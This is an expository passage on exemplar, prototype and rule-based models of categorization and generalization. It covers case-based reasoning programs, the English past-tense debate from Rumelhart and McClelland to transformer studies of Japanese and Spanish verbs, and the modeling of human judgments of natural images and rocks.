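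Near neighbors become scarce when there are many features, even if every feature is relevant. To guarantee that nearly every new item has a stored one within a distance of 0.1, Aha and colleagues divide the space into cells small enough that any two items in the same cell are that close. They then require enough training items to reach every cell except those where items are very unlikely to fall. With two features that run from 0 to 1, this takes 15 × 15 = 225 cells. By the same formula, ten features take 32¹⁰ cells, which is more than a thousand trillion. A program may need far fewer examples in practice if real items occupy only a small part of the space, but the proof doesn't establish this.

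### Case-based reasoning

The programs described so far can only copy an answer. In case-based reasoning, a program stores a record of how it or someone else handled a whole problem, such as a patient's illness or a legal dispute, and adapts the old solution to a new problem. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a four-step cycle in which the program retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the result if it fails, and retains whatever may help later.

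CHEF, a program Kristian Hammond developed in the 1980s, invents recipes for Szechwan dishes. In one of Hammond's examples, someone asks for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF retrieves a recipe for beef with green beans and reuses it, replacing the beans with broccoli. It then tries the recipe in a simulated kitchen, where the broccoli comes out soggy. CHEF traces the problem to the liquid that beef gives off as it fries, and revises the recipe so that the broccoli cooks separately. It retains the new recipe with a warning about frying meat and crisp vegetables together, so it can avoid the problem next time.

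The recipe for beef with green beans had worked well and contained no hint of these problems, so a program that copied its nearest neighbor would have produced soggy broccoli. To adapt the recipe, CHEF needed knowledge that Hammond had supplied in a general form, applicable to many dishes: broccoli can replace green beans, frying beef releases liquid, liquid spoils crisp broccoli, and cooking the ingredients separately prevents this. The stored case was a good starting point, but much of the generalization depended on this knowledge.

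Programs differ in where they use such knowledge. PROTOS, a classification program built by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, needs general knowledge to retrieve a stored case, but then simply copies that case's category. It uses the features of a new case to find possible categories, then compares the case with the most typical stored members of each. When a feature doesn't match, PROTOS searches a network of facts about the subject for an explanation of the difference. If the explanation is weak, it moves on to a related case. When a feature is unfamiliar, it prompts the user to relate the feature to its existing knowledge. Two cases can therefore count as similar even if their descriptions have little in common.

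CASEY, Phyllis Koton's program for diagnosing heart failure, has a detailed model of how the disease works. The model can diagnose patients without any stored cases, but it is slow. CASEY therefore stores each diagnosis with a causal explanation of the patient's symptoms. For a similar patient, it uses rules to adjust the old explanation, and if that fails, it runs the full model and stores the result. Aamodt and Plaza regard the cases mainly as a way to save time. Logan's theory of skill similarly combines memory of past examples with a slower general method.

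A program can also reuse the method that led to a solution instead of the solution itself. Analogy/Prodigy, a planning program, stores the choices it made while solving a problem, the reasons for them, and the attempts that failed. Given a new problem, it works through the same choices again, trying the successful ones first. The new plan can differ quite a bit from the old one because the program makes each choice for the new situation.

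HYPO, a legal program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, uses past court cases to build arguments for both sides of a new dispute rather than to reach a single answer. The same precedent can help one side because of its similarities to the dispute and the other side because of its differences, so someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

Case-based reasoning is most attractive where nobody has a good general theory. At Lockheed, workers had to decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven and where to put them. Only a few experienced people could do this well, and they had few general rules to pass on. From 1990, a program helped by retrieving earlier oven loads, both successful and unsuccessful. General Dynamics first used a rule-based program to choose and fit valves in shipbuilding, but it proved brittle and hard to maintain. In 1990 the company introduced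 a case-based program, which handled 20,000 problems over about ten months and cut costs by about 10 percent compared with handling them by hand. This figure doesn't show how much better the cases were than the rules. The developers had also used the old rules to organize the cases and to fill the first case library.

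## The English past tense: stored words, rules and analogy

Linguists and psychologists have also long argued over rules and stored cases, mostly about the English past tense. Most English verbs are regular and add -ed, as in *walk* and *walked*. People pronounce this ending as a *t* in *walked*, a *d* in *hugged* and an extra syllable in *needed*, depending on the verb's last sound. The irregular form *went* has nothing in common with *go*, but many irregular verbs form small families, such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang*, or *cling–clung* and *fling–flung*. One list that researchers often use has 4,253 verbs, of which only 218 are irregular, though these include many of the most common verbs in the language.

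A child who already says *came* or *went* may switch to *comed* or *goed* for a while and later return to the adult form. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because accuracy falls and then recovers. Adults don't say these forms, so the child must have made them from a pattern in other verbs.

In 1958 Jean Berko introduced a test in which children completed sentences with the plural or past tense of nonce words, which are words invented for an experiment. Linguists still call this kind of test a wug test, after one of her words, *wug*. Nobody can have memorized *wugged*, so anyone who produces it is generalizing. The test doesn't show whether the person used a rule or an analogy with stored words.

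### Rumelhart and McClelland's network

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) explains how it worked. The network's input had a fixed size but words vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones. For example, *cat* becomes #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. They then described each group by coarser properties, called Wickelfeatures, such as a vowel followed by two consonants of particular kinds. Words that sound alike usually share many Wickelfeatures.

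Each output unit stood for one Wickelfeature of the past tense and turned on if the weighted sum of its inputs was high enough. When a unit gave the wrong answer during training, the network adjusted that unit's weights to bring it closer to the right answer. The network contained no rule or list of verbs. All the verbs changed the same weights, as the items did in Knapp and Anderson's network, so learning *sing–sang* also pushed *ring* toward *rang*, and hundreds of regular verbs pushed almost every verb toward -ed.

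The model's output was a set of Wickelfeatures, not a word. To turn it into a word, Rumelhart and McClelland listed likely past tenses by hand, such as *break*, *broke*, *brake* and *braked* for *break*, and chose the one whose features were closest to the output.

Rumelhart and McClelland began training their network with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. The network first learned the irregular verbs correctly, then started to regularize them, and then recovered, much as children do. It also produced the right past tense for many of the 86 rarer verbs kept out of training. Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that children could learn the past tense without forming a rule.

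### Pinker and Prince's objections

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a 121-page critique of the network in 1988 (Hayes 2000, *A Phonologist’s View of the Past Tense Controversy*). Their simplest objection was that the network had not learned the past tense very well. By their estimate, its strongest response was correct for only about 67 percent of verbs. It did worst on words unlike any it had learned, such as the made-up verb *ploamph*, which people inflect easily.

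Its errors also differed from children's. It produced blends such as *ated*, which children rarely say, and it treated regular verbs as irregular, turning *ping* into *pang*, whereas children mostly treat irregular verbs as regular.

Pinker and Prince traced some of the network's problems to how it coded words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words break into the same set of Wickelphones, so the network could not have told them apart. *Slit* and *silt* have no Wickelphones in common, although they contain the same four sounds. Speakers evidently hear such words as similar, since sounds often switch order as a language changes, as when English *brid* became *bird*.

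A code based only on sound also cannot distinguish homophones such as *ring* and *wring*, whose past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*.

Finally, they argued that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The network began to regularize when its training suddenly included many more regular verbs. But in the speech children hear, the ratio of regular to irregular verbs stays about the same while they learn.

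Several of these objections apply to Wickelphones or to the training schedule, and a better network could avoid them. The problem with *ploamph* is more general, because any learner that relies on similar examples needs some way to respond when it has none.

### Two mechanisms or one

Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorize irregular past tenses and form regular ones with a rule that adds -ed to any verb. Retrieving *went* from memory blocks the rule, so a child who can't retrieve it in time says *goed*. Similar items in memory reinforce one another, so people occasionally extend an irregular pattern to a new verb, such as when they give *splung* as the past tense of the made-up verb *spling*. The memory part of this account is close to an exemplar theory.

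Theories with a single mechanism also predict that people will say *splung*, so the argument turned to regular verbs. In 1993, Sandeep Prasada and Pinker tested people on made-up verbs and found that the more a verb resembled existing irregular verbs, the more willing people were to give it an irregular past tense. Resemblance to existing regular verbs had no such effect on regular past tenses, as one would expect if they come from a rule that applies to any verb, whatever its other properties.

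In *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, Eddington (2000) reproduced these results with two programs that contain no rules and inflect new verbs by analogy with stored ones. Regular verbs make up about 95 percent of verbs and end in almost every English sound, so nearly any new verb will have regular neighbors, and having a few more makes little difference. The lack of a similarity effect for regular verbs is therefore weaker evidence for a rule than it first appears.

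McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, list three predictions of the dual account: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply equally to all verbs whatever their sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately from the memory. A single network for all verbs predicts the opposite in each case, and they argue that the evidence favors the network. The third prediction seemed to have the most support, because some patients have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones. But a single network can also show this pattern if irregular forms depend more on a word's meaning and regular forms more on its sound, because damage to meaning or sound would then affect one kind of verb more than the other. Other researchers have questioned the patient findings.

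### The Minimal Generalization Learner

In *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes proposed a third account, with many rules and no analogy. Their program builds its rules from single words. From *miss–missed*, it forms a rule that adds *t* to *miss* and nothing else, and from *press–pressed*, it forms another for *press*. It then combines what the two rules have in common into a broader rule that adds *t* after an *s* that follows a certain kind of vowel. Repeating this over thousands of verbs produces a large collection of rules, from very narrow ones to one that adds the regular ending to anything.

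The program measures how reliable each rule is by dividing its hits (the verbs it gets right) by its scope (the verbs it could apply to). A rule with few examples might look perfect by luck, so the program adjusts for this. If a rule has h hits in a scope of n, the program calculates:

p = (h + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

confidence = p − z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The number z sets how much the program lowers the confidence of rules based on few verbs. If z is 1, a rule that is right for 5 verbs out of 5 has a confidence of only 0.79, while one that is right for 990 out of 1,000 has a confidence of 0.99.

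More than one rule may apply to a new verb. For *gleed*, a rule based on verbs such as *need* gives *gleeded*, and a rule based on *read*, *lead* and *breed* gives *gled*. The program rates each form by the confidence of the best rule that produces it.

A single irregular verb can lead a program to overrate a rule. In an example from Albright and Hayes, the program has a rule that adds *t* after consonants such as *p*, *s* and *g*, which is right for 300 of the 360 verbs it covers. (A separate sound rule turns the *t* into *d* where necessary.) When *burn–burnt* is added, the program forms a broader rule that adds *t* after any consonant. This rule is right for 301 of 511 verbs, a reliability of 0.59, so *prant* becomes a fairly good past tense for the nonce verb *pran*. But the narrower rule already accounts for 300 of those 301 verbs, and the broader rule is right for only one of the 151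 verbs it adds. Albright and Hayes added a correction that lowers the score of such rules. To their surprise, people gave forms like *prant* quite high ratings, and the program matched people best with the correction switched off. They suspected that Americans rated these forms highly because *burnt* sounds literary.

### Rules and analogy on the same nonce verbs

Albright and Hayes trained the program on the 4,253 verbs and used its predictions to choose four kinds of nonce verb. *Blafe* should sound good only as a regular verb, *spling* only as an irregular one, *bize* as either and *gude* as neither. In one experiment, people heard a nonce verb in a short dialogue and supplied its past tense. In another, they rated possible past tenses from 1 to 7.

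Across 41 verbs, the program's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones. The correlations with how often people volunteered each form were 0.695 and 0.333, respectively. Albright and Hayes calculated the correlations for regular and irregular forms separately because people liked regular forms better overall, and a program could otherwise have scored well just by rating every regular form above every irregular one.

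The result for regular forms counts against the dual account. Every English verb that ends in *f*, *s*, *sh* or the *th* of *froth* is regular, and people gave especially high ratings to regular forms of nonce verbs with these endings, such as *blafed*. Albright and Hayes call such a group an island of reliability. A single rule for all regular verbs does not explain this preference. Competition from irregular forms might lower the ratings of some regular forms, as when *splung* makes *splinged* sound worse, but statistical tests showed that this could not explain the whole effect.

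Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, tested whether analogy could explain these ratings instead. Their second model, adapted from Nosofsky's GCM, scores a new past tense only by the verb's similarity to existing verbs. They decided in favor of rules because this model failed in two ways.

The similarity-based model could not find patterns that depend on one abstract property of a word. *Laugh*, *miss* and *wish* belong to the same island of reliability because of their last sounds, and otherwise have little in common. A model that adds up overall similarity also counts verbs that resemble *blafe* in ways that don't matter, such as those beginning with *bl*. Attention weights might help by making the last sound count for more. But different patterns depend on different parts of the word, so the model might need separate weights for different verbs, as Aha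 and Goldstone's model did for large and small squares.

The analogical model also favored implausible forms because of a single very similar verb. Suppose the nonce verb *zay* is at distance 1 from *say* and at distance 4 from ten regular verbs. With the GCM's exponential formula and a sensitivity of 1, *say* contributes a similarity of 0.37 and the ten regular verbs together contribute 0.18. The model would favor *zed*, by analogy with *said*. The rule program needs at least two similar verbs to form a general rule, and it gives less weight to rules with little support.

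These are failures of one analogical model, and defenders of analogy have replied that others do better. In later experiments with nonce verbs, the GCM and the rule program each explained some of people's preferences that the other missed. When Kirov and Cotterell trained the rule program on 80 percent of a similar list of verbs, it rated the regular form highest for every verb, including the irregular ones it had trained on. Albright and Hayes consider this appropriate because they think people produce irregular forms only by remembering them. Their rules therefore explain how people judge new verbs, but speakers must still memorize forms such as *went*.

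Both of their models count each verb once, however common it is. Linguists call the number of different words that show a pattern its type frequency, and the number of times those words occur its token frequency. Experiments suggest that people extend patterns mainly according to type frequency. *Went* occurs very often, but it is only one verb, and people don't form other past tenses like it.

### Ambridge's case against stored abstractions

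In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) extended analogy to all of language, arguing that children need no stored abstractions for anything from the sounds of words to whole sentences. On his account, speakers store what they hear and produce new forms by comparing many stored examples on the spot, giving more weight to those most similar for the purpose at hand.

Ambridge mainly argues that no abstraction correctly separates the forms English allows from those it doesn't. English has *netted* and *bet* as past tenses, but not *setted* or *jet*. A rule that adds -ed to verbs ending in *-et* gives *netted* but also *setted*, and a rule that leaves them unchanged gives *bet* but also *jet*. Splitting the verbs into smaller groups to fix this will eventually produce groups of one, which are just stored words. Ambridge also cites evidence that speakers keep details an abstraction would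 discard. For example, they prefer new past tenses that resemble existing ones, and they have an advantage with word sequences they have heard often.

The argument from *netted* counts against theories that rely on abstractions alone, but not against the dual account, in which speakers memorize *set* and *bet* and those memories block the rule. Evidence that people store particular verbs doesn't show that they inflect new ones without a rule.

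The journal published Ambridge's article with commentaries. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) replied that the brain seems both to learn quickly from particular experiences and to slowly extract what they have in common. They were not convinced that the brain's ample storage space, or an exemplar model's better performance in one imaging study, was a good reason to give up abstractions. Another objection came from syntax. Someone who can say "my cat's tail" can also say "my neighbor's cat's tail", which puts one possessive phrase inside another. The two phrases are alike mainly in their structure, so a speaker who extends one to the other by analogy must already represent that structure.

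Some commentators agreed with Ambridge's conclusion but not with how he reached it. In *Anti-representationalism in language development research*, Knabe and Vlach (2020) denied that the field had ever agreed on stored abstractions and complained that he hadn't defined analogy clearly. They also thought he had given too little weight to forgetting. The features that matter for a word's meaning recur each time a child hears it, while accidental ones do not. If children forget the accidental features sooner, their memories of single events come to resemble an abstraction, even though they never tried to form one.

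Ambridge changed his mind within a year. In his reply, *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), he accepted that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was largely a false one. He now proposed that people store the examples they hear and also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, as multi-layer networks such as GPT-3 do. He still regarded traditional categories such as "determiner" as rough approximations of what people and networks learn.

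Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, dismiss the original proposal as a broad sketch and treat a language model as a working version of it. They asked a version of GPT-3 to rate sentences such as "Someone laughed the man" and "Someone made the man laugh". Across verbs, its preferences between the two constructions correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters. This is a much closer match than any model has achieved on the past tenses of invented verbs, but these verbs were real and had appeared many times in the model's training data. Ambridge and Blything say that such a model stores its input "or in some other sense" represents it, which leaves open how much of any one sentence the weights retain. Tests with invented words, such as those on the endings *-ity* and *-ness*, address that question more directly.

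### Recurrent networks return to the past tense

By 2018 neural networks had improved greatly, and Kirov and Cotterell revisited Pinker and Prince's objections. They used an encoder-decoder, which reads one word sound by sound and then writes another the same way. It keeps the sounds in order and uses the same code for a sound wherever it occurs, so it represents *slit* and *silt* as different but related. It also produces whole words without a list of candidates.

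They trained it on 80 percent of 4,039 verbs, each counted once. It learned nearly all of these, including the irregular ones, and correctly inflected 98.9 percent of the unseen regular verbs in the final test. It gave most of the unseen irregular verbs regular forms, such as *throwed*, as a person might who had never heard the real form. The few it got right, such as *retell* and *sling*, mostly had close relatives in the training set. It made no blends like *ated*. So a single network can recall exceptions and apply the regular pattern to new verbs, which Rumelhart and McClelland's network could not do reliably.

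Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network matched people's answers to Albright and Hayes's nonce verbs better than the rule program did. *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) checked this claim by training the same design twenty times from different random starting weights. All twenty networks learned the real verbs, but their correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's network happened to be among those that matched people's answers more closely.

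People also differ in their answers, so Corkery and colleagues treated each of fifty networks as one participant and pooled the networks' answers. The table shows correlations with the human data for the rule program, single networks (averaged over ten) and the pooled networks.

| Human data | Forms | Rule program | Single network | Fifty networks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Regular | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
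| Ratings | Irregular | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Answers volunteered | Regular | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Answers volunteered | Irregular | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The older rule program did better on three of these four comparisons, and on six of eight when Corkery and colleagues also compared rankings. The pooled networks produced too many irregular forms. For *chind*, they most often produced *chound*, while people most often left the verb unchanged.

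The networks' answers to nonce verbs were most like people's after only ten passes through the training verbs, when the correlations were 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. At that stage the networks got 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs right. After a hundred passes they got about 93 percent right, but their answers to nonce verbs were less like people's. Adult speakers can inflect real irregular verbs and still respond to nonce verbs as people do. A network's recall of its training verbs is therefore a poor guide to whether it generalizes as people do. These results don't prove that people use two mechanisms, since another network design might avoid the conflict.

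### Transformers on Japanese and Spanish verbs

Researchers have since moved to transformers, the design behind current language models. *How do we get there?* (2022) repeated the English test with transformers and again found only a weak correlation with human judgments. More recent studies have turned to languages whose regular and irregular patterns differ from those of English.

Zhang (2026), in *When Irregularity Helps*, trained two transformers on Japanese past tenses, and both were right about 98 percent of the time. A disproportionate share of the errors involved one kind of verb, which made up only 37 of the 3,958 verbs. These verbs look like the regular verb *taberu* ("eat"), whose past tense is *tabeta*, but their past tense has a double *t*, as in *akirekaetta* ("was shocked"). The transformers often left out the doubling, apparently following the pattern of the 1,298 regular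 verbs of the *taberu* type. When Zhang removed the 37 verbs from both training and testing, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. But one of the transformers had made only eight errors, two of them on these verbs, so a few words could change the result. Zhang didn't test speakers, who might find the same verbs hard.

Spanish allows a direct comparison with people. In about 7 percent of Spanish verbs, the "I" form of the present tense shares a special stem with the whole present subjunctive, the forms used for wishes, doubts and the like. *Poner* ("put") has *pongo* ("I put") and the subjunctive forms *ponga* and *pongas*, but *pones* ("you put"). Linguists call this the L-shaped pattern, and neither meaning nor sound seems to explain why these forms share a stem. In a 2015 study by Andrew Nevins and colleagues, 107 Spanish speakers read two forms of a made-up verb, such as *llutes* ("you"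 form) and *lluso* ("I" form), and supplied a third. Someone following the L-shaped pattern would use *llus-* in the subjunctive, but the speakers used the L-shaped stem only 33 percent of the time.

*Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney) tested the same verbs on transformers trained on real Spanish verbs, with L-shaped verbs making up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the training set. The transformers used the L-shaped stem 43 to 49 percent of the time. People favored the regular alternative for every nonce verb. The transformers had little overall preference, though those trained mostly on L-shaped verbs leaned toward the L-shaped forms.

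Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues also measured how similar each nonce stem was to real L-shaped stems, using a formula derived from Nosofsky's. Similarity affected the answers of the transformers trained with 10 or 50 percent L-shaped verbs, but it had no detectable effect on people's answers. On this test, the networks behaved more like an exemplar model than the speakers did. The result for speakers may be specific to the task, because Nevins and his colleagues had invented stem changes that real Spanish verbs don't have, to discourage analogy. Italian has a similar pattern, and in a study where people only had to pick between two answers, about 60 percent of Italian speakers preferred the L-shaped form.

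Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) compared five transformer designs in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*. Each received the sounds of the verb and labels for person, number and mood. Three designs encoded a label the same way wherever it appeared in the input, while the other two encoded it differently depending on its position. When L-shaped verbs made up 10 percent of the training data, the first three correctly produced 68 to 70 percent of the forms of real verbs they had not seen, compared with 53 and 59 percent for the others. Only those three also grouped *pongo* with the subjunctive forms, as the L-shaped pattern requires. When L-shaped verbs made up 90 percent, all five designs got only 24 to 29 percent of regular forms right, so they were following whichever class was more common and had no default regular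 rule.

The three better designs generalized to unseen real verbs, grouping their forms correctly, but did not extend the whole pattern to nonce verbs with stem changes that no real verb has. They carried the special stem from one subjunctive form to another but not to the "I" form, as if they had learned that subjunctive forms go together. People, by contrast, used the special stem more readily in the "I" form than in the subjunctive.

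## Human judgments of natural images modeled with neural network features

A model can start from sounds to compare an invented verb with real ones. Models of laboratory categories start from a few features that the experimenter chose, such as size or the angle of a line. A photograph of a dog has no predefined features. Its pixels record the color at each point, but two photographs of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel. Prototype and exemplar models both need a better description of the image to predict people's answers.

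Multidimensional scaling can produce descriptions of images from people's similarity ratings, but the number of pairs to rate grows with the square of the number of images. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories* describes a set of 360 rock photographs, which has 64,620 pairs. A set of 10,000 photographs has almost 50 million pairs.

Researchers can describe images with less work by using a neural network that classifies images. The network turns an image's pixels into new sets of numbers, layer by layer, and researchers can use the numbers from a late layer as the image's features.

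### Reweighting the features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested whether neural network features match people's judgments of how similar images are. They collected ten similarity ratings for every pair of images in six sets of 120, including animals, fruits and furniture. They calculated the network's similarity for each pair by multiplying the two images' values on each feature and adding up the products. These similarities predicted people's ratings fairly well but missed some of their structure, such as the clear groups that people's ratings of the animals formed.

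They then gave each feature a weight, much like the attention weights in the GCM:

s(i, j) = w₁f₁(i)f₁(j) + w₂f₂(i)f₂(j) + …

Here f₁(i) is the value of image i on the first feature. With thousands of weights to set, the formula could easily overfit, so Peterson and his coauthors penalized large weights and tested the predictions on pairs they had not used for fitting. The weighted features explained nearly twice as much of the variation in people's ratings, and the groups of animals appeared. But weights that worked for fruits did not work for animals, so no single correction made the network's features match people's.

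### Half a million judgments

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used network features to compare prototype and exemplar models on a large scale. Their images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. About 2,570 people each sorted 200 enlarged images, producing 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images, about 51 per image. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how much people disagree about each image. On average, they chose the official category 95 percent of the time, and they were unanimous on about a third of the images. They most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

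Battleday and his coauthors represented the images in five ways. The two simplest were the raw pixels and a hand-designed summary of edge directions. A third came from BiGAN, a network that learns from images without category labels. The other two came from AlexNet and DenseNet, which had learned to classify 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images and correctly classified about 82 and 93 percent of the test images, respectively.

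Both kinds of model used the GCM's formula for choosing a category, with its exponent γ, extended to ten categories. A prototype model puts in an image's similarity to each category's average, and an exemplar model puts in its total similarity to the category's members. Similarity again falls exponentially with distance, but the distance between an image y and any point z now uses squared differences:

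d(y, z) = w₁(y₁ − z₁)² + w₂(y₂ − z₂)² + …

The models also differ in how many feature weights they fit. The classic prototype model weights all features equally. The "linear" prototype model and the more flexible of the two exemplar models have one weight per feature, while the "quadratic" prototype model has a separate set of weights for each category. With DenseNet's 456 features, the linear model has 457 parameters, the exemplar model 458 and the quadratic model 4,561.

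The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Every model predicted people's answers poorly from pixels, edges or BiGAN's features, and the more flexible models predicted them well from AlexNet's or DenseNet's. DenseNet's own output probabilities already predicted answers well for images that people agreed on. The quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model improved on them mainly for ambiguous images. The best prototype model was 3 percent better than the network's output and 2 percent better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer. The classic prototype model, which uses plain averages without reweighting, did less well.

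The published paper concludes that prototype and exemplar models perform comparably. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), made the stronger claim that prototype models outperform exemplar models. Both versions report the same number of judgments, and the preprint's results section also describes the two kinds of model as comparable on average. The preprint based its stronger claim on the best single model for each set of features, which was always a prototype model. Some of those were "hyperplane" models, which learn the boundaries between categories from people's answers instead of computing an average. The published version leaves out the hyperplane models, adds the pixel features and a set of simulations, and warns that features from classifiers may favor prototypes.

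An earlier, smaller study slightly favored the exemplar model. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) modeled 302,778 judgments of whether an image showed a bird or a plane. With features from AlexNet's last layer, the exemplar model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the best prototype models, 0.67 for the network's own output and 0.63 for a prototype model with equal weights. Disagreement between people limited any model to about 0.77. When the researchers first reweighted the features to match similarity ratings, the same exemplar model fell to 0.60 and the best prototype models fell only to 0.67, so the ranking can depend on how researchers prepare the features.

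### Why an average is enough

Suppose that items have a single feature, on which the members of category A have the values −2 and 2 and the members of B have −1 and 1. Both categories average 0, so a prototype model cannot distinguish them. An exemplar model can correctly place a new item with the value 1.8 in A, because the nearest stored item is the one at 2. If a network replaces the feature with its square, both members of A move to 4, both members of B move to 1, and the new item moves to 3.24. The new item is now closer to A's average, so a prototype model also places it in A, although the items themselves are the same.

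Training a classifier encourages this kind of rearrangement. As *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) points out, the last layer of such a network only computes weighted sums of the features. It can therefore separate categories only with flat boundaries, and the earlier layers have to arrange the images so that flat boundaries work. A prototype model with equal weights draws the same kind of boundary. If a and b are the averages of two categories, the difference between the squared distances from y to each is:

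|y − a|² − |y − b|² = 2(b − a)·y + |a|² − |b|²

The squares of y's own features cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, just as in the network's last layer.

Distances also behave differently when there are many features. Suppose the members of a category scatter around their average a, independently on each of D features, with the same variance v. The squared distance from a new item y to a member is then, on average:

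|y − a|² + Dv

The second part does not depend on y. If the categories are equally spread out, it is also the same for each category, so only the distance to the average determines which category is closest.

With few features, distances to individual members vary widely around this value, so it matters which items are in memory. With many features, the variations largely cancel. If the scatter follows a normal distribution and y is a typical member, the standard deviation of the squared distances is 87 percent of their mean with two features but only 6 percent with 456. An exemplar model with many features therefore behaves much like a prototype model unless its sensitivity is high. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect. *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* reports that a space with far fewer dimensions can still predict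 people's similarity judgments.

Battleday and colleagues tested how the number of dimensions affects the models by simulating categories at five levels of complexity. Prototype models did well on simple, well-clustered categories with any number of dimensions. On complex categories with few dimensions, exemplar models came to outperform prototype models as the number of training items grew, as in many laboratory studies. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes one such study, in which five people learned categories of circles separated by strongly curved boundaries and an exemplar model fitted their answers best. But in the simulations with many dimensions and many training items, the two kinds of model did equally well even on complex categories.

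Prototype models also performed as well as exemplar models on pixels and edges, features that were not designed to suit flat boundaries between categories. Battleday and his coauthors cite this as evidence that the classifiers' training does not fully explain why prototype models do as well. This evidence is weak, though, because no model predicted people's answers well from those features.

A prototype model's success with these features doesn't show that the network or the person stores a prototype. The researchers computed the averages themselves from labeled images, and a network can produce features that work well with averages without storing any averages. The features also carry information from the 50,000 images the network trained on, so the model draws on much more than ten averages. Nobody knows which dogs and ships the participants had seen in their lives, let alone which ones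 they remembered.

### Rocks

Experiments on rocks give researchers more control over what people have seen, because few people know the categories beforehand. Most early rock experiments, including some in Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel's *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, used only three training examples per category. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) set up conditions that should favor prototypes in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*. Participants learned ten categories of igneous rock, such as granite and obsidian, from nine photographs each. They took one test immediately and another a week later, and 58 completed both.

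The test included old photographs, new rocks and retouched copies of some old photographs, which the researchers had rotated, cropped and made lighter or darker so that people could tell them from the originals. All three kinds were about equally far from the category averages, so a prototype model predicts similar accuracy on each. Instead, people were most accurate on the old photographs, then the retouched copies, then the new rocks, both immediately and after a week.

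Smith and Minda's combination of prototypes with memory for exact items can explain the advantage of the old photographs but not that of the retouched copies. People seem to have classified rocks by their similarity to particular rocks they remembered. However, the retouched copies had no advantage in the basalt and diorite categories.

The table compares how well three models fitted people's answers to each photograph. The score penalizes both poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better.

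| Model | Immediate test | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype | 45,304 | 49,461 |
| Prototype plus memory for exact items | 41,090 | 47,350 |

The exemplar model still underestimated people's accuracy on new rocks. Nosofsky and his coauthors thought the most likely reason was that people had noticed features missing from the model's description of the rocks.

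Recognition tests give separate evidence that people remember individual rocks. In *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, Nosofsky and Meagher (2022) had 82 people learn to sort 180 photographs into igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks, then asked which of 540 photographs they had seen before. People answered "old" for 57 percent of the training photographs, 41 percent of retouched copies and 36 percent of other new photographs. An exemplar model's predictions for individual photographs had a correlation of 0.70 with people's answers, compared with 0.30 for Anderson's clustering model and 0.00 for a prototype model. This shows that people kept information about particular rocks while learning the categories, but not that they used it to classify. In *Tests of a hybrid-similarity exemplar model of context-dependent memorability*,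 Nosofsky, Ehinger and Osth (2025) later studied how distinctive features and the number of studied rocks in a category affect recognition.

Broad rock categories can be hard to summarize with an average. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017) compares compact categories with dispersed ones, whose members have less in common. People learned the dispersed categories better when they had to learn the subtypes at the same time.

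Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar gave three reasons why their results might differ from those in the 2019 preprint. First, classifier features may not be the basic features that people use. Second, the best prototype models had about ten times as many adjustable weights as the exemplar model. Third, the preprint's exemplar model had to use a random sample of examples because nobody knew which ones people had learned from. The published version partly addresses the second reason, since the linear prototype model also did comparably with about as many adjustable numbers as the exemplar model. The first reason fits the explanation for why the models converge. The thirteen rock features came from people's similarity judgments and ratings. No classifier had rearranged the rocks, and there were few features, so distances to particular rocks could matter more.

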